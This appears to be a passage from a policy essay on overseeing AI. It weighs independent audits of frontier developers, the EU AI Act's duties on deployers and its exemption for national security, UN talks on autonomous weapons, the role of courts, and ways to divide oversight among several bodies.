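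Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and it is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord, which companies signed in September, would bring in auditors sooner. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors a month before they know what standard the auditors will apply. The accord is also voluntary, so a company can leave if it no longer likes the terms.

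### What outside auditors can add

Experts rated outside audits highly before any of these laws existed. In a 2024 survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 specialists about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI models. The three that did best were third-party audits before release, risk assessments before release, and reporting incidents and sharing security information. More than 60 percent of the experts agreed that each would work in all four risk areas the survey covered, including discrimination and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

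The survey recorded what experts expected in 2024, when experience with such audits was limited and models were much less capable. It also concerned audits of models before release. An auditor could confirm that a developer's classifiers stop most requests for help with a weapon, but not learn how an agency uses the same model on a classified network.

Auditors are probably strongest in technical skill, because a specialist firm can hire people a state regulator cannot afford. Their access depends on what the developer has to show them. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, for example, relied largely on information from Anthropic. Most auditors have no power to stop a release, though a regulator or a customer could act on their findings.

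The main weakness of auditing is a lack of independence, because a company that hires its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. Financial auditing has the same problem. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors, restricted the consulting work they could sell to companies they audited, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. AI regulators could copy these rules. They could also assign auditors to developers and charge the developers a fee, so that an auditor's income would not depend on pleasing the developer.

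To check how AI is used as well as how it is developed, a law would have to send auditors to deployers too. An auditor at a police force, for example, could compare the log of searches with the cases cited to justify them. This work requires less knowledge of how models are trained and more of police procedure, so it might suit a different kind of firm or an existing inspectorate.

### The European Union's rules on use

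The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) comes closer to governing use. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, but it also bans certain practices regardless of the model used, such as using only a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime. The Act classes other uses as high-risk, including some profiling by police during criminal investigations. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign trained people to oversee those systems and must normally keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

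The Act also covers cases where a prompt gives a general-purpose model a new use. An organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use its supplier did not intend takes on the supplier's legal duties. A police force that turned an office assistant into a profiling tool would therefore have to assess and document it much as a developer would. If someone notices the new use, this restores some of the discipline that Relins and Birks found in task-specific tools.

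National regulators can demand documents, order a system withdrawn and impose fines. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. However, each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

The exemption for military, defence and national security work matters much more for the protesters. The Act does not cover systems that public or private organisations supply or use exclusively for these purposes. A police force that profiles protesters in a criminal investigation has to follow the Act, but an intelligence service that profiles them for national security does not. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the better framework for military AI. Exempt agencies must still follow constitutional and human-rights law, but they do not have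 to keep the Act's logs, carry out its assessments or answer to its regulators. The Act therefore gives outsiders the least help with the uses that are hardest for them to discover.

### International talks on autonomous weapons

International law on military AI is at a much earlier stage. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

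The decision therefore commits governments to a process and does not yet forbid anything. Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval before attacking. A government could change that with an update after the inspectors leave. Records of past attacks would be better evidence, though few militaries would show them to a rival.

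International rules could still help domestic overseers. The Senate committee's bill requires autonomous weapons to operate consistently with applicable treaties, so if the United States joined a treaty on these weapons, Pentagon reviewers and anyone who checks their work would have a firmer standard than "appropriate" judgment. A nonbinding text would have less effect, although courts and military lawyers might use it to interpret existing law.

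### Courts

Courts are the most independent of these institutions, and they can order an agency to stop. They can also compel the government to produce internal documents, as Judge Lin's use of Michael's memo about Anthropic shows. Judges usually lack technical training, but they can hear expert witnesses. Many disputes about surveillance also depend more on who searched what than on how a model works.

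It is difficult to get a case before the courts. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law on foreign-intelligence surveillance. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to. A protester whose profile exists only on a classified network faces the same obstacle.

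Congress could reduce this problem by requiring agencies to notify people once secrecy is no longer necessary, or by letting an independent office bring cases for people who do not know they are affected. It could also require a judge's approval before a search, as the deleted warrant clause would have done in some cases. That approval does not depend on the target learning of the search, and it makes an official explain the search's purpose to someone outside the agency.

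### The case against relying on institutions

Institutional oversight can be slow. The Pentagon's assessment team has a year and a half to write a method for judging models that may be obsolete by the time it finishes, and diplomats needed 13 years to agree to start drafting. But delay matters more for some rules than for others. A required test score soon becomes outdated, while a requirement for a warrant to search location records applies whichever model does the searching, so legislators do not have to revise it after every release. The annual defence bill also gives Congress a regular chance to correct mistakes, provided its members can agree.

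Secrecy is a stronger objection, because an outside auditor or journalist cannot examine a classified network. But the government can give selected overseers security clearances. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a special US court, already reviews secret surveillance programmes, and congressional committees receive classified briefings. However, the court usually hears only the government's side, and legislators may be unable to tell the public what worries them. If the committees choose to release them, unclassified notices such as those on weapons waivers at least let the public learn that officials have made an exception.

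Good records can partly make up for a shortage of inspectors. Suppose an agency makes a million searches a year and 400 of them break the rules. An inspector who reads 1,000 searches at random has only about a one in three chance of finding a violation, and would need to read nearly 7,500 for a 95 percent chance. Now suppose the agency marks the 20,000 searches whose results named Americans, and all 400 violations are among them. The inspector would need to read only about 150 of the marked searches for the same 95 percent chance. This works only if the agency marks the searches honestly and the inspector can check the marks.

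The most serious objection is that overseers often answer to the people they oversee. The secretary can choose who reviews a weapon, and the department can ask Congress to cut the budget of the office that tests it. Rules can reduce this dependence, for instance by giving an overseer a fixed term, its own budget and a duty to report directly to Congress. They cannot remove it, because somebody always appoints and pays the overseer. A legislature whose majority supports the executive also may not want to know what an inspector has found.

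A developer's refusal to lift model-level limits may be no more dependable than a regulator that the government controls, because developers depend on their customers for revenue and the Pentagon has shown that it will try to punish one that refuses. A developer that wants to keep its limits therefore also needs courts that will protect it. The better response to weak overseers is to divide oversight among bodies that depend on different people. An agency's own staff could keep the log, an outside inspector with a security clearance could search it, a judge could order the agency to stop, and Congress could withhold money if the agency ignored the order. Officials would then have to mislead or win over several of these bodies to hide a prohibited use for long.
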